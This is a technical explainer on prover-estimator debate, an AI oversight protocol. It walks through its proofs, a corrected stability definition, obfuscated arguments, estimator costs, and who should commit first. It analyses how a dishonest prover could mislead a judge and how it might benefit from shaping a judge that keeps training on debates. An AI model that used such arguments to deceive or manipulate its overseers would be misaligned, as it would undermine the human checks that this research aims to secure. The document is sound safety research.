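Alice never needs to say "about right", because Bob's probability for a true claim can't be too high. She can carry out the last step because provability means she knows the answer to every subclaim.

If Bob is honest and knows all the answers, his opening probability is 0 or 1 and the draw always matches Alice's answer. She gets r^(d+1), which equals G. Every later reward is zero, because Bob's probabilities agree with each other and with the human judge.

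Now suppose Bob lies. Let e_(d+1) be the error in his opening probability, and let e_k be his largest error on any subclaim in round *k*. Compared with being honest, he gains or loses as follows:

**Opening.** Bob gains r^(d+1) × e_(d+1), because the draw now matches Alice's answer less often.

In round k, for k from d down to 1, Bob's probability for the current claim is off by e_(k+1), because Alice picked the subclaim with the largest error in the previous round. In round d, e_(d+1) is the error from the opening. Bob's new probabilities are off by at most e_k, so by stability they imply an error of at most ρ × e_k for the current claim. Alice gains if the new error is smaller than the old one and loses if it is larger. Bob gains at most r^k × (ρ × e_k − e_(k+1)).

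**Human check.** The judge gives the correct verdict, and Bob loses e_1.

Bob's total gain is therefore at most

r^(d+1) × e_(d+1) + [sum over k = 1 to d of r^k × (ρ × e_k − e_(k+1))] − e_1

Since r = 1/ρ, the term r^k × ρ × e_k is the same as r^(k−1) × e_k. This is exactly what Bob loses in the following round because of the same error, so the errors e_1 to e_d all cancel. What remains is

(r^(d+1) − r^d) × e_(d+1)

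Because r is at most 1, this is never positive. Bob can't gain by lying, so Alice gets at least G.

An example shows the cancellation (own calculation). Let ρ = 2 and *d* = 3, so that G = 1/16. Each claim splits into two subclaims that both have to hold, and all of them are true. Alice answers yes, and Bob gives her a 0% chance of being right. He then stays consistent for as long as he can by always splitting his doubt evenly between the two subclaims and giving no chance to both being false.

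| Stage | Weight | Bob's probability for the current claim | Alice's average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening | 1/16 | 0 | 0 |
| Round 3 | 1/8 | 0 | 0 |
| Round 2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Round 1 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 0 |
| Human check | 1 | 7/8 | 1/8 |

Alice loses the opening reward of 1/16. She gets nothing in the next three rounds, because Bob's probabilities agree with each other. But in the end Bob has to assign probability 7/8 to a true claim, which the judge rules true. Alice gets 1/8, twice what she would have earned against an honest Bob. Bob avoids losing 1/16 in the opening but loses 1/8 later, so he ends up 1/16 worse off than if he had been honest.

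Bob wouldn't have done better by giving in sooner. If he tells the truth about the subclaims in round 3, his probability for the current claim jumps from 0 to 1, and Alice gets 1/8 × 1. If he waits until round 2, it jumps from 1/2 to 1, and Alice gets 1/4 × 1/2, which is also 1/8. Each split halves the error he has to admit, but the weight doubles.

If the weights didn't grow, Bob could profit by starting honestly and lying later. Suppose every round has weight 1 and Bob correctly gives the question 100%. In round 3, he says that exactly one of the two subclaims is false. This implies 0% for the main claim, so Alice, who said "too low", loses 1. In round 2, Bob tells the truth. His probability for the current claim rises from 1/2 to 1, and Alice gets only 1/2 back. With the real weights, she loses 1/8 in round 3 and gets 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/8 back in round 2, so Bob's lie gains him nothing (own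 calculation).

Alice's strategy depends on Bob's play only when she picks a subclaim, because she looks at his probabilities to do so. She can therefore commit to it openly. Even if Bob has studied her strategy, he can't push her reward below G, so in the leader-follower model G is a lower bound on what the prover can get on these questions by going first.

### The mistake in the 2025 version

The June 2025 version of the paper had the same overall plan but defined stability on the wrong probabilities. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras corrected the definition in July 2026 with three new co-authors, Chen, Li and Xun.

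In the earlier version, Bob went through the subclaims in order, and his probability for each could depend on the answers to the ones before. A split was stable if small errors in all these conditional probabilities led to an even smaller error in his probability for the main claim. In Brown-Cohen and Irving's example, if Bob believes each subclaim with 90% probability, he should believe the main claim with, say, 95%.

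The 2026 version uses marginal probabilities instead. The marginal probability of a subclaim is its overall chance of being true, regardless of whether the others are true. Bob has to defend this probability when Alice picks a subclaim.

The difference matters when Bob's errors come together. Suppose that 11 studies all support a claim, that the claim needs a majority of them, and that Bob gives each study a 10% chance of being wrong. Bob could mean several things by this (own calculation):

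- If he treats the errors as independent, the chance that at least six studies are wrong is about 0.03%.
- If he says that either all 11 are wrong or none are, the chance is 10%.
- If he says that either none are wrong or exactly six are, with every set of six equally likely, the chance is about 18%.

All three have the same marginal errors of 10%. But in the all-or-none case, once the first study turns out wrong, Bob's probability that the second is wrong is 100%. His conditional probabilities are far off, so the 2025 definition, which covered only small conditional errors, put no limit on the damage. The rules still allow Bob to answer like this, and Alice can confront him only with the 10% error on whichever study she picks. Completeness has to hold against every Bob, so the definition has to cover all of his strategies.

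An unreviewed amateur post, *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*, shows how the same arithmetic affects the evidence itself. The first version of the paper included a theorem that enough independent evidence, combined through repeated majority votes, can make an argument stable. The post describes evidence that looks independent but shares a source of error, such as a faulty assumption behind every study. Each piece is rarely wrong, so spot checks find nothing unusual. But when one piece is wrong, they all are, so the majority is wrong as often as a single piece, and more evidence of the same kind doesn't help. Even a slight correlation between errors can make any amount of evidence worth no more than 100 independent pieces.

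The post shows how much the theorem depended on its assumption of independence. It doesn't claim that the theorem was wrong, and it acknowledges that the paper had already listed verifying independence as an open problem.

The corrected definition covers every joint distribution with small marginal errors, however Bob correlates them. This rules out the hope in the 2025 version that a split could turn a 10% error into a 5% one, because ρ can't be below 1 for marginal errors. The corrected version therefore allows errors to grow from level to level and sets the weights to match. In the 2025 post, each round had to count more than twice as much as the one before. Now the factor is ρ, and a fragile argument earns a smaller reward.

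The new definition addresses errors in Bob's estimates but not faults that people share. If a dozen studies have the same hidden flaw and the human judge would accept each of them, Alice can still give a stable argument for the wrong conclusion.

### Arguments in which every step has to hold

In the comments on the 2025 post, Thomas Kwa asked what kind of claim might have no stable argument. Beth Barnes, who had described the obfuscated arguments problem with Christiano in 2020, answered that the definition seemed very strong. As she read it, the error in a claim had to be smaller than the largest error in its subclaims. This would exclude every argument in which errors can accumulate, such as a proof that needs all its steps to be correct.

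Irving didn't dispute this in his reply, but added that an argument must be provable as well as stable and compact (reasonably short). Without the provability requirement, stability would be too easy to get. Mathematicians can rewrite a problem in a very redundant algebraic form, so that there are always many independent pieces of evidence for the answer. But this doesn't help if Alice can't answer the resulting subclaims.

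Both comments are about the first version. The corrected version no longer excludes chains of steps. It gives them ρ = *q*, the worst possible value, and a correspondingly small reward. For an argument with 12 subclaims per split and a depth of 3, the figures are as follows (own calculation):

| What the combining rule requires | ρ | Honest reward G |
|---|---|---|
| All 12 subclaims hold | 12 | 1/20,736 |
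| More than half hold, and 8 of 12 do | 4 | 1/256 |
| More than half hold, and all 12 do | 2 | 1/16 |

A long chain of splits makes G small even when each split is narrow. The program that ran for a million steps splits in two each time, so ρ is only 2, but it takes 20 splits to reach a single step, so G is 1/2^21, or about one in two million. Somebody who checked one step at random would find a single mistake about once in a million tries (own calculation). Brown-Cohen and colleagues make the same comparison in general terms. In an ordinary recursive debate where the opponent disputes subclaims at random, it takes about *q^d* debates to catch one flaw, while their protocol needs on the order of ρ^d debates for a useful training signal. This advantage disappears if ρ equals *q*.

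So Barnes's objection still has force, though for a different reason. An honest prover with a long chain of steps is guaranteed a reward, but one so small that it would hardly affect training.

How much this matters depends on how many questions have stable arguments that the prover can give. Barnes thought it plausible that the honest debaters in her experiments had used the wrong tactics and could have relied more on independent lines of evidence. She also thought it was easy to find questions with no compact, stable argument, though these might be rare. One of her examples, which she credits to Christiano, is a model that has learned to translate a language without seeing any translations. The model may translate a sentence correctly but have no short argument for its translation that a person could follow.

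Brown-Cohen and colleagues hope that most important questions fall into two groups. Some depend on every detail, as mathematical proofs do, and debaters could write these in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step. Others depend on a lot of noisy evidence, as most empirical science does, and prover-estimator debate could handle those. Nobody has shown that questions divide this way, or that the protocol needs stability. In a comment on the post, Jacob Pfau suggested testing how often stable arguments exist by having debaters argue over questions such as whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another. The debaters would see the textbook's proof, but the judge wouldn't. A dishonest debater could offer a different valid proof, so the honest one would have to argue from what makes a proof natural. Pfau wasn't sure what independent evidence of naturalness would look like.

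Barnes didn't think the protocol solved the examples in her 2020 post. She had always seen the problem as the honest arguments that a cautious judge would reject. Prover-estimator debate has a similar weakness. If Alice knows the right answer but has only an unstable argument for it, the rules may not reward her for giving it. A dishonest Alice doesn't benefit from instability, because the limit on her reward depends only on how well Bob can choose his probabilities.

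## How the estimator answers a fixed prover

The second half of Theorem 6.1 limits what Alice can earn by answering wrongly. A protocol with such a limit is called sound. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for every strategy Alice might fix, Bob has a strategy that holds her expected reward to at most

G × (the share of questions she answers correctly) + η

The designer can make η (eta) as small as they like, but a smaller η requires a larger Bob. The expected reward is an average over both the questions and the protocol's random draws.

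With ρ = 2 and *d* = 3, G is 0.0625. Let η be 0.00125, which is 2% of G. If Alice answers 90% of questions correctly, Bob can limit her reward to 0.0575. If she is always wrong, he can limit it to 0.00125. An honest prover who meets the conditions of the completeness half on every question secures 0.0625, so wrong answers reduce Alice's reward (own calculation).

This limit holds without assuming stability or provability, so it also covers fragile and obfuscated arguments. But it applies only on average, so the prover can still get lucky on a particular question and earn far more than G.

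### A false subclaim that nobody can find

In the factoring example, Bob knows that Alice's answer is wrong. He gives it a 0% chance of being right, so she earns nothing in the opening. Suppose she splits the candidate factors into ten intervals and exactly one of her ten "no factor here" claims is false, but neither debater has any idea which one.

Bob says that exactly one claim is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. This implies a 0% chance that all ten are true, which matches his opening probability, so Alice again earns nothing. It also implies that each claim has a 90% chance of being true.

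Alice now picks a claim and has to say whether Bob's estimate is too low or too high. If she says "too low", she is right nine times in ten, but gains only 0.1 each time because that is how far off Bob is. One time in ten, the claim is false and she loses 0.9. Her average gain is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0. If she says "too high", the signs reverse and the average is still zero (own calculation).

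Further splits don't help her. If she divides the chosen interval into ten smaller ones, Bob gives a 90% chance that none of them contains a factor and a 1% chance that any particular one does, which is consistent with his earlier 90%. He only has to state how uncertain he is, whereas in ordinary recursive debate he would have to name the false claim.

This works because Alice doesn't know which interval contains the factor either. If she did, she would pick it and say "too high", and Bob would be off by 0.9. So Bob's probabilities have to reflect whatever Alice knows and can use against him. In the theorem, he finds this out by consulting Alice's strategy. Because that strategy is a fixed function, he can check which claim she would pick.

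A real model may know things that its opponent can't extract this way. In the comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, a reader called Gurkenglas asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. Irving replied that the paper assumes both debaters have the same heuristics, as copies of one model would. He thinks Alice shouldn't be able to hide things from a similar model that can see her reasoning or context. If Alice is much stronger than Bob, he expects her to find arguments that Bob can't defend against.

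### Probabilities that pass every test

The proof needs a precise definition of "as good as the truth, as far as Alice can tell". The definition comes from *Outcome Indistinguishability* (2020), in which Dwork, Kim and colleagues asked what it means to say that one person has a 70% chance of surviving cancer for five years. The person either survives or doesn't, and nobody can repeat the experiment.

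Outcome indistinguishability is defined by a kind of audit. A medical board receives patients' files, each with an outcome attached. The outcomes are either real or drawn at random from a program's predictions, so that a patient with a predicted 70% chance of survival survives in 70% of draws. The predictions are outcome indistinguishable if the board can't tell which kind of outcomes it has.

Predictions that pass the audit can still be wrong. Suppose that half the patients are certain to survive and half are certain to die, but no feasible calculation can separate the two groups. A program that gives everyone a 50% chance passes the audit, although 50% isn't any patient's true chance of survival. This is a concern in medicine, but in debate passing the audit is enough for Bob, because Alice can only exploit errors that she can detect.

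Brown-Cohen and colleagues adapt the definition to a split with *q* subclaims. An answer pattern is one combination of yes and no, and Z is the set of all possible patterns, so |Z|, the number of patterns, is 2^q. A test takes the question, an answer pattern and Bob's distribution, and gives a score between −1 and 1. For each test, compare two averages over all questions:

- the average score when the pattern consists of the true answers
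- the average score when the pattern is a random draw from Bob's distribution

Bob's probabilities are indistinguishable from the truth if these averages differ by less than a small number δ (delta) for every test in a given collection. Here the collection is all small programs that can call Alice's strategy a few times, so it includes any test that uses her choice of subclaim or her verdict of "too low" or "too high".

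How large the predictor must be depends on how much access the tests have to it. Dwork and colleagues consider auditors who see only outcomes, auditors who also see the prediction for each patient in the sample, auditors who can run the program on any patient they like, and auditors who can read its code. For the first two groups, a predictor of size proportional to the size of the tests divided by δ² is enough. For auditors who can run the program at will, the predictor they construct grows exponentially in 1/δ², and they give evidence that some exponential growth is unavoidable. In debate, Alice sees Bob's probabilities for the claims in front of her but can't run his strategy on other questions, so the smaller kind of predictor is enough.

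### The loop that builds the estimator

Algorithm 1 in the paper constructs Bob's probabilities by correcting them again and again:

1. Start by giving every answer pattern the same probability.
2. Look for a test whose two averages differ by δ or more.
3. If there is no such test, stop.
4. If the true answers score higher on the test than Bob's draws, raise the probability of each pattern in proportion to its score. If they score lower, reduce it in the same way.
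5. Adjust the results so that they are probabilities again, with none below zero and a total of 1. Then return to step 2.

This is a form of online gradient descent, a standard method that responds to each error with a small step in the direction that reduces it fastest.

Suppose Alice says "too low" about one type of claim, 80% of these claims are true, and Bob gives each of them 50%. One test gives a score of 1 if Alice says "too low" and the answer is yes, and 0 otherwise. On these claims, the average score is 0.8 with the true answers and 0.5 with Bob's draws. The loop raises Bob's probability for this type of claim until the difference is too small to matter. He still can't tell which of the claims are true, but Alice no longer gains much by saying "too low".

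Alice sees Bob's probabilities before she reacts, so she may behave differently when he changes them. Each pass through the loop therefore reruns her strategy on his latest probabilities.

The loop has to stop because every correction brings Bob measurably closer to the truth. Dwork and colleagues show this for yes-or-no predictions by tracking the squared error. The same argument works for answer patterns (own calculation). For each question, take the difference between Bob's probability for each pattern and the true one, which is 1 for the correct pattern and 0 for the others. Square these differences, add them up and average over the questions. At the start, the result is 1 − 1/|Z|. If a test shows a gap of at least δ, a correction of step size *s* lowers the error by at least

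2 × s × δ − s² × |Z|

With s = δ/|Z|, the drop is at least δ²/|Z|. Step 5 can't undo it, because moving to the nearest valid set of probabilities never takes Bob further from the truth. The error can't fall below zero, so there are fewer than |Z|/δ² corrections.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues instead use a general guarantee for online gradient descent, which implies that after T corrections, the average gap found by the tests is at most 3√|Z|/√T. Since every gap is at least δ, T is at most 9|Z|/δ². Both arguments give T = O(|Z|/δ²), where O means "up to a constant factor".

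The number of corrections doesn't depend on the number of tests. This matters because the tests include everything that can be built from any strategy available to Alice, so there are enormously many of them when Alice is a neural network. The tradeoff is that the number of corrections grows faster with |Z|, but it doesn't also grow with the number of weights in the debaters' networks.

### Adding up the rounds

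Bob needs probabilities for the opening and every round after it. The proof constructs them in the order of the debate, because his earlier probabilities affect which subclaims Alice picks and therefore which claims come up later.

Alice's reward for matching the random draw is one of the tests. If the draw were always the true answer, she would earn G times her accuracy on average. When the draw comes from Bob's probabilities instead, she can earn at most δ more than that on average.

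**Rounds d to 1.** Alice's reward in a round depends on a pattern drawn from Bob's distribution over the new subclaims. Because this reward is also a test, replacing the drawn pattern with the true answers changes her average reward by less than δ.

After the replacement, the combining rule gives the correct answer to the current claim. Alice's reward is then r^k × (her +1, −1 or 0) × (the correct answer − Bob's earlier probability), so her average reward can be positive only if she can tell which way Bob was wrong about the subclaim she picked. Another test, applied to the previous round, detects this by multiplying her +1, −1 or 0 by the answer to the subclaim she would pick. Her remaining advantage is therefore also less than δ, and her average reward in the round is below 2δ.

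In a human check, the judge supplies the verdict, so there is no draw to replace. Because Alice's evidence is one fixed body, the verdict on each piece doesn't depend on how the debate went. The same test therefore limits her to δ.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues sum these limits to get G × accuracy + (2d + 1)δ and set δ = η/(2d + 1). This report counts the human check separately, which gives 2d + 2 instead of 2d + 1 and changes only the constant factor in the complexity (own calculation).

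The proof doesn't require stability, because it doesn't depend on how errors spread from subclaims to the main claim. It doesn't require provability either, because the true answers only have to exist. The weights are at most 1, so the rewards stay within the range allowed for a test.

### What the estimator costs

The theorem puts the size of Bob's strategy at

O(q × 2^(3q) × n × d²/η²)

where *n* is the length of the question in bits. Size is the number of simple operations, and any of them may be a call to Alice. The factors have the following origins:

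- The loop makes up to about 2^q/δ² corrections.
- Each correction needs a score for all 2^q answer patterns.
- The authors allow another factor of 2^q for writing out the whole distribution.
- Each test takes about *n* × *q* operations, since it has to read *q* subclaims and may call Alice once for each.
- Because δ = η/(2d + 1), the factor 1/δ² grows as d²/η².

Suppose every claim depends on a majority of three subclaims, two of which are true. Then ρ = 2, and with *d* = 3 and η = 0.00125 as before, the formula gives about 9 billion × *n*, ignoring constant factors (own calculation). For a question of 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters, that is about 9 trillion operations. The whole argument has only 27 subclaims at the bottom level, so a person could check them all.

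Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe Bob's effort as comparable to Alice's. They mean that if *q* stays fixed, the computation he needs grows only moderately as questions get longer. This comparison is normal in complexity theory, but it leaves out factors that would dominate in practice. Adding one subclaim per split multiplies Bob's computation by more than eight, and halving η quadruples it.

The advantage over checking everything is also narrower than it first appears. For the limit on Alice's reward to be useful, η has to be well below G, because otherwise the extra η could make up for her wrong answers. If η is a fixed fraction of G, then 1/η² grows as ρ^(2d+2). So each extra level multiplies Bob's cost by about ρ², while it multiplies the cost of checking the full argument by *q*. Bob saves work only if ρ² is below *q*, with some margin to cover the factor *n*, and only for deep enough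 arguments (own calculation):

| Each claim needs a majority of | ρ² | *q* | Does Bob eventually save work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 subclaims, 2 of them true | 4 | 3 | No |
| 12 subclaims, 8 of them true | 16 | 12 | No |
| 12 subclaims, all true | 4 | 12 | Yes |

In the last case, debate takes less work than checking everything only when the argument is very large. With 12 subclaims, 2^(3q) is about 69 billion. For a 1,000-bit question and η at 2% of G, a whole debate takes less work only from a depth of about 51, when the argument has around 10^55 pieces (own calculation, ignoring constants).

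These figures describe the estimator in the proof, and a much smaller one may be enough. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether Bob's size has a lower limit when ρ is constant. The formula is therefore poor evidence about how large a trained estimator would need to be, but it does mean that nobody has yet proved a saving for arguments of a realistic size.

### Why nobody can run the loop

Step 2 of the loop compares Bob's probabilities with the true answers to every subclaim that might come up. If those answers were available, debate would be unnecessary. Brown-Cohen and colleagues state that the algorithm "cannot be run", because finding the true answers would take exponential computing power.

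The proof uses the loop to show that a small estimator exists. The loop outputs a list of corrections, each specifying which test to apply and in which direction to move the probabilities. An estimator with this list could compute its probabilities by calling Alice and applying the corrections, without knowing any true answers. The theorem guarantees that a short enough list exists for every Alice, but it gives no practical way to find one.

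In medicine, the algorithm of Dwork and colleagues can learn from a sample of real outcomes, because after five years the hospital knows who survived. A debate about a hard question produces no such record, only a human verdict on one piece of evidence. Designers could train an estimator on questions with known answers, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will work on other questions. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained a small model on truth labels from stronger models and report that the debates still didn't produce reliably truthful reasoning.

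Jacob Pfau raised the issue in the comments on the 2025 post. Beth Barnes had written that the result shouldn't change many minds about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. Pfau asked whether she thought that refuting a dishonest prover was actually inefficient, and that the existence of small Bobs was "too weak to be practically relevant". Barnes replied that she had never claimed soundness was unachievable, since a judge can achieve it by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. Her concern was the honest arguments that get rejected. No one in the thread answered Pfau's question.

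The theorem shows that, for a fixed *q*, some Bob can answer obfuscated arguments without being vastly more powerful than Alice. If no such Bob existed, no amount of training could help. Training still has to find one, which may be hopeless, since a short list of corrections can be as hard to find as the factors of a large number.

A newer protocol by Li and colleagues avoids the search. Alice must answer every subclaim. Bob first calculates how fragile her argument would be if those answers were right, and she loses at once if the fragility exceeds the permitted ρ. Otherwise, he picks a subclaim at random, using probabilities from the same linear program as ρ. For example, if Alice says that 8 of 12 studies support a drug, Bob picks one of those eight at random. If the claim that most of the studies support the drug is false, he has at least a 1 in 4 chance of picking a study she misreported.

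Over *d* rounds, Bob catches a wrong answer with probability at least 1/ρ^d, whatever Alice's strategy. With ρ = 4 and *d* = 3, this is 1 in 64, so about 300 debates on the same question would expose her with 99% probability. By the formula for prover-estimator debate, the estimator would need about 10^21 × *n* operations for the same argument, with η at 2% of G (own calculations). Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better than ρ^d human judgments if it treats the judge as a black box that only answers questions. In their protocol, Bob only has to understand how Alice's conclusion depends on her subclaims. He doesn't need to know the true answers or have a copy of Alice to consult.

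## Why the prover commits first

The two halves of Theorem 6.1 differ in who has to adapt to whom. Leaving aside the few questions where its conditions fail, they come to this:

- There is a prover that earns at least G against every estimator.
- For every prover, there is an estimator that holds it to G × accuracy + η.

In the first statement, a single honest Alice works against all Bobs. The second allows a different Bob for each Alice, so it doesn't imply that a single Bob works against every Alice.

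These two statements fit a game in which Alice leads. A leader values each strategy by what it earns after the follower's best response. The first statement gives a minimum value for Alice's honest strategy, and the second gives a maximum for every strategy that involves wrong answers. Comparing these values doesn't require a single strategy for Bob that does well against all of Alice's strategies.

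A toy game with made-up numbers (own example) shows what happens if the order changes. Alice can answer correctly or tell one of two lies, and Bob has time to prepare for only one of them.

| Alice's payoff (Bob's is the negative) | Bob prepares for lie 1 | Bob prepares for lie 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Alice answers correctly | 2 | 2 |
| Alice tells lie 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Alice tells lie 2 | 3 | 0 |

If Alice commits first, either lie earns her 0 because Bob prepares for it, so she answers correctly and gets 2. If Bob commits first, she tells whichever lie he hasn't prepared for and gets 3, so he can no longer make lying unprofitable. An honest Alice would still get 2, so completeness holds in either order.

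The game also has no Nash equilibrium in pure strategies. In a Nash equilibrium, Bob's strategy has to ensure that Alice can't gain by switching to any other strategy. If Alice leads, he only has to respond well to the strategy she has fixed.

If a debate reached a Nash equilibrium in pure strategies, the guarantee would still hold (own reasoning). Alice could switch to the honest strategy and earn at least G against Bob's current strategy, so she must already be earning that much. Bob could switch to the estimator that soundness provides, so she can't be earning more than G × accuracy + η. Her accuracy is therefore at least 1 − η/G, or 98% when η is 2% of G. But a Nash equilibrium requires more of Bob, and one in pure strategies may not exist.

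### Where the proof needs a fixed prover

Brown-Cohen and colleagues have the prover, Alice, commit first. She can do so because their honest prover wins however much computing power her opponent, Bob, has. They construct Bob by repeatedly playing Alice against herself, which they can do only once her strategy is fixed. The proof relies on this in two places.

Bob's circuit calls Alice to apply each correction to his probabilities. If another prover replaces her, Bob still corrects for Alice's behavior.

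The other is the set of claims that Bob has to be good at. His probabilities pass the tests on average over the claims that come up, and Alice's splits and choice of subclaim determine which claims those are. Suppose that Bob can judge claims about the first half of a program's run but gives 50% to every claim about the second half. An Alice who always pursues the first half gains nothing from his ignorance of the second. An Alice who knows the answers for the second half and always goes there is right every time about whether his probability is too high or too low, and it is always off by 0.5.

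The dependence on which claims come up seems the harder of the two to remove (own reasoning). In the opening, every prover faces the same questions. Extra tests don't add to the number of corrections, so a single Bob could pass every prover's opening tests at once, provided he can call different provers at different steps. After the first split, each prover brings its own mix of claims. A correction that helps with one prover's claims can make Bob worse on another's, and the argument that the loop must stop assumes a single mix.

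### If the estimator went first

If the estimator committed first, it would need probabilities that no available prover could exploit, on every claim those provers could reach. The true answers would work, but finding them takes exponential computing power. An estimator without that power is wrong about some claims, and a prover that chooses its strategy afterwards can look for those errors.

Bob might do better by committing to a mixture of estimators. In the toy game, if he prepares for each lie half the time, either lie earns Alice 1.5 on average, so she prefers the 2 she gets for a correct answer. The minimax theorem could show that such a mixture exists for the real game, but only if Bob can also limit Alice's expected payoff from every *mixture* of provers.

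Soundness against single provers isn't enough for this. If the 3s in the table were 5s, Bob could still hold Alice to 0 on either lie when he knew which one was coming. But if she flipped a coin to choose between the lies, she would earn 2.5 on average whatever he prepared for, which is more than she gets for the truth (own calculation).

Theorem 6.1 covers provers that are fixed functions, so using the minimax theorem would first require extending that result to mixtures of provers. If Bob faced a known mixture of *m* provers, he could check which of them would have said what Alice has said so far, then average those provers' tests. This should multiply his computation by about *m*, though nobody seems to have proved it. If the extension works for every mixture, the minimax theorem gives one mixture of estimators that holds every prover to G × accuracy + η (own reasoning).

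How many estimators would the mixture need? In *Simple Strategies for Large Zero-Sum Games with Applications to Complexity Theory*, Lipton and Young proved that a player can get close to the best possible mixture by choosing uniformly from a short list of pure strategies. According to *Stochastic Games with Distributional Entropy Objectives* (2026), Althöfer found this independently. If the opponent has *c* pure strategies and payoffs span a range of 1, a list of slightly more than

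ln(c) / (2ε²)

strategies comes within ε of the optimum. The proof draws the list at random from the optimal mixture and shows that some draw must work against all *c* opposing strategies.

The logarithm greatly reduces the number of estimators needed, because the number of possible provers is enormous. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that its logarithm is about as large as the number of weights in the debaters' networks. But ε has to be small compared with G, so the number of estimators is still large. If ρ = 2 and *d* = 3, Alice's total reward spans a range of about 3.8. If the mixture may then fall short by at most 2% of G, the formula gives about 5 × 10^16 estimators for a prover with a billion 16-bit weights (own calculation).

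Bob would run only one of them in each debate, so a debate would take no longer. But he would have to store or generate all of them, and training would have to find them. *On the Number of Iterations for Dantzig-Wolfe Optimization and Packing-Covering Approximation Algorithms* describes games in which a much shorter list would not be enough. Debate may not be one of those games, and a neural network might represent a long list compactly. Still, proving that a small estimator exists is much easier if the estimator faces only one prover.

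### When the judge learns too

Elsewhere in the theory of checking untrusted systems, the checker usually commits first. In an interactive proof, a weak verifier questions a powerful prover and then accepts or rejects a statement. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) studies an efficient version in which an honest prover needs only moderate computing power, but one fixed verifier must resist every dishonest prover, even one with unlimited power. Prover-estimator debate avoids this order by having the prover commit first.

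*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang et al., 2021) turned the idea into a game between two neural networks. The verifier's goal is to answer a yes-or-no question correctly, and the prover's goal is to get the verifier to say yes, whatever the correct answer is. The prover sends one message, and then the verifier decides. A good outcome is a verifier that some prover can always convince when the correct answer is yes and that no prover can fool when it is no.

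The eight versions compared differ in who chooses a strategy first and when the players see the question. A verifier that sees the question before choosing its strategy can always say yes or always say no, whichever is correct, and learns nothing about checking. Only two versions give a good outcome in every equilibrium, and in both the verifier commits first and sees the question afterwards.

The argument for a leading verifier assumes that some reliable way of checking exists. A leading verifier that uses an unreliable one makes mistakes. It could avoid them by switching to the reliable one, because the prover would then respond with correct proofs, the only messages the verifier would accept. So no unreliable verifier is at equilibrium. If both choose at the same time, they can get stuck with a verifier that ignores all messages and a prover that sends useless ones, since neither gains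 by changing alone.

In a small counterexample to letting the prover lead, the question is whether a hidden bit is 1. Both values are equally likely, and the verifier sees only the prover's message. The prover can either reveal the bit or always send a blank message. The prover's penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the verifier gives to yes.

- If the prover commits to revealing the bit, the verifier learns to say yes to 1 and no to 0. When the bit is 0, it gives yes a probability of zero, and the prover's penalty is infinite.
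- If the prover commits to blank messages, the verifier can do no better than 50% each way. With logarithms to base 2, the prover's penalty is 1.

The prover therefore chooses to say nothing useful, which Anil and colleagues call flooding the zone. It would do so even without the infinite penalty. If the verifier never went below 1%, the prover's average loss from revealing the bit would still be about 3.3 (own calculation). Whether or not the prover reveals the bit, the verifier gives yes an average probability of 50%. But the logarithm falls so steeply at very low probabilities that the prover does better with 50% every time than with a mixture of high and low.

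To test whether a trained verifier could lead, Anil and colleagues froze it and kept training the prover against it. One task was to find a small blue plus sign in a 10 × 10 image, where the verifier could see only the parts that the prover pointed it to. Whenever the frozen verifier reported a blue plus, it was correct, even against the improved prover. Under the same test, a verifier trained with a prover that always helped it was wrong every time it reported one. These results come from the best of four training runs on a very easy task, but they show how badly a verifier can do if it was trained only with a cooperative prover.

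*Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) found that having the verifier commit first isn't always enough. Anil and colleagues had assumed that perfect checking was possible, but Hammond and Adam-Day allow errors. They call a protocol valid if two error rates add up to less than 1: how often the verifier rejects a true statement from the honest prover, and how often it accepts a false one from the most misleading prover.

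In one example, the inputs are 0 to 3 and the verifier should accept the odd ones. The verifier accepts the message 1 always, the message 0 with probability 3/8, and the message 2 with probability 5/8. An honest prover sends 1 for odd inputs and 0 for even ones. The protocol is valid because no available prover can get an even input accepted with probability above 5/8. But when the input is 2, a prover whose goal is acceptance does better by sending 2 instead of 0, so the honest prover and this verifier are not in equilibrium.

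The solution is to score both players on their worst questions instead of the average. In that game, a protocol is valid exactly when it is an approximate equilibrium with the verifier leading. The approximation can be loose. If the best valid protocol has a total error of 0.1, the prover may fall short of its optimum by up to 0.9 (own calculation from the paper's definition).

They also trained language models to check Python programs, some with a subtle bug inserted. With their best protocols, the verifier was about 11% more accurate than one trained alone. The training didn't use the methods they describe for leader-follower games, so the results give little evidence about who should lead.

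None of this conflicts with having the prover lead in prover-estimator debate, because the judge there isn't a player. Brown-Cohen and colleagues make the judge part of the rules, along with the reward formula, and the designer fixes both before either debater chooses a strategy. In effect the judge goes first, as Anil and colleagues recommend, followed by Alice and then Bob (own reasoning). Bob isn't a judge either, since he gains by lowering Alice's reward and nobody relies on him for the final answer.

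Alice can also choose which answer to defend, while the prover in the counterexample always argues for yes. Suppose the correct answer is yes half the time, and Alice always says yes and offers subclaims that nobody can assess. Bob can then limit her payoff to G/2 + η. If she instead answers correctly and has a stable argument that she can prove, she secures G, so she has a reason to be informative (own calculation).

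This depends on the judge staying fixed. If the judge were a model that developers kept training on the debates, it would become a third player, and Alice could benefit from shaping what it learns. Hammond and Adam-Day would see a drawback in freezing the judge, because they expect checking to scale better when the verifier can learn the protocol. Prover-estimator debate gives up that flexibility so that Alice can't influence the judge through training.

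### What Bob has to know about Alice

The proof lets Bob call Alice at any step to see how she would respond to probabilities he hasn't announced yet. If she becomes more powerful, the number of calls stays the same, but each one takes more computation. A weaker model can't make the calls unless it has access to her.

Gurkenglas asked about a flaw that only Alice can find, which is a case where Bob lacks that access. Suppose a report depends on ten calculations, exactly one of which is wrong, and only Alice knows which. The debate has one split, followed by the human check. All ten calculations have to be right, so ρ = 10 and an honest prover is guaranteed only 1/100.

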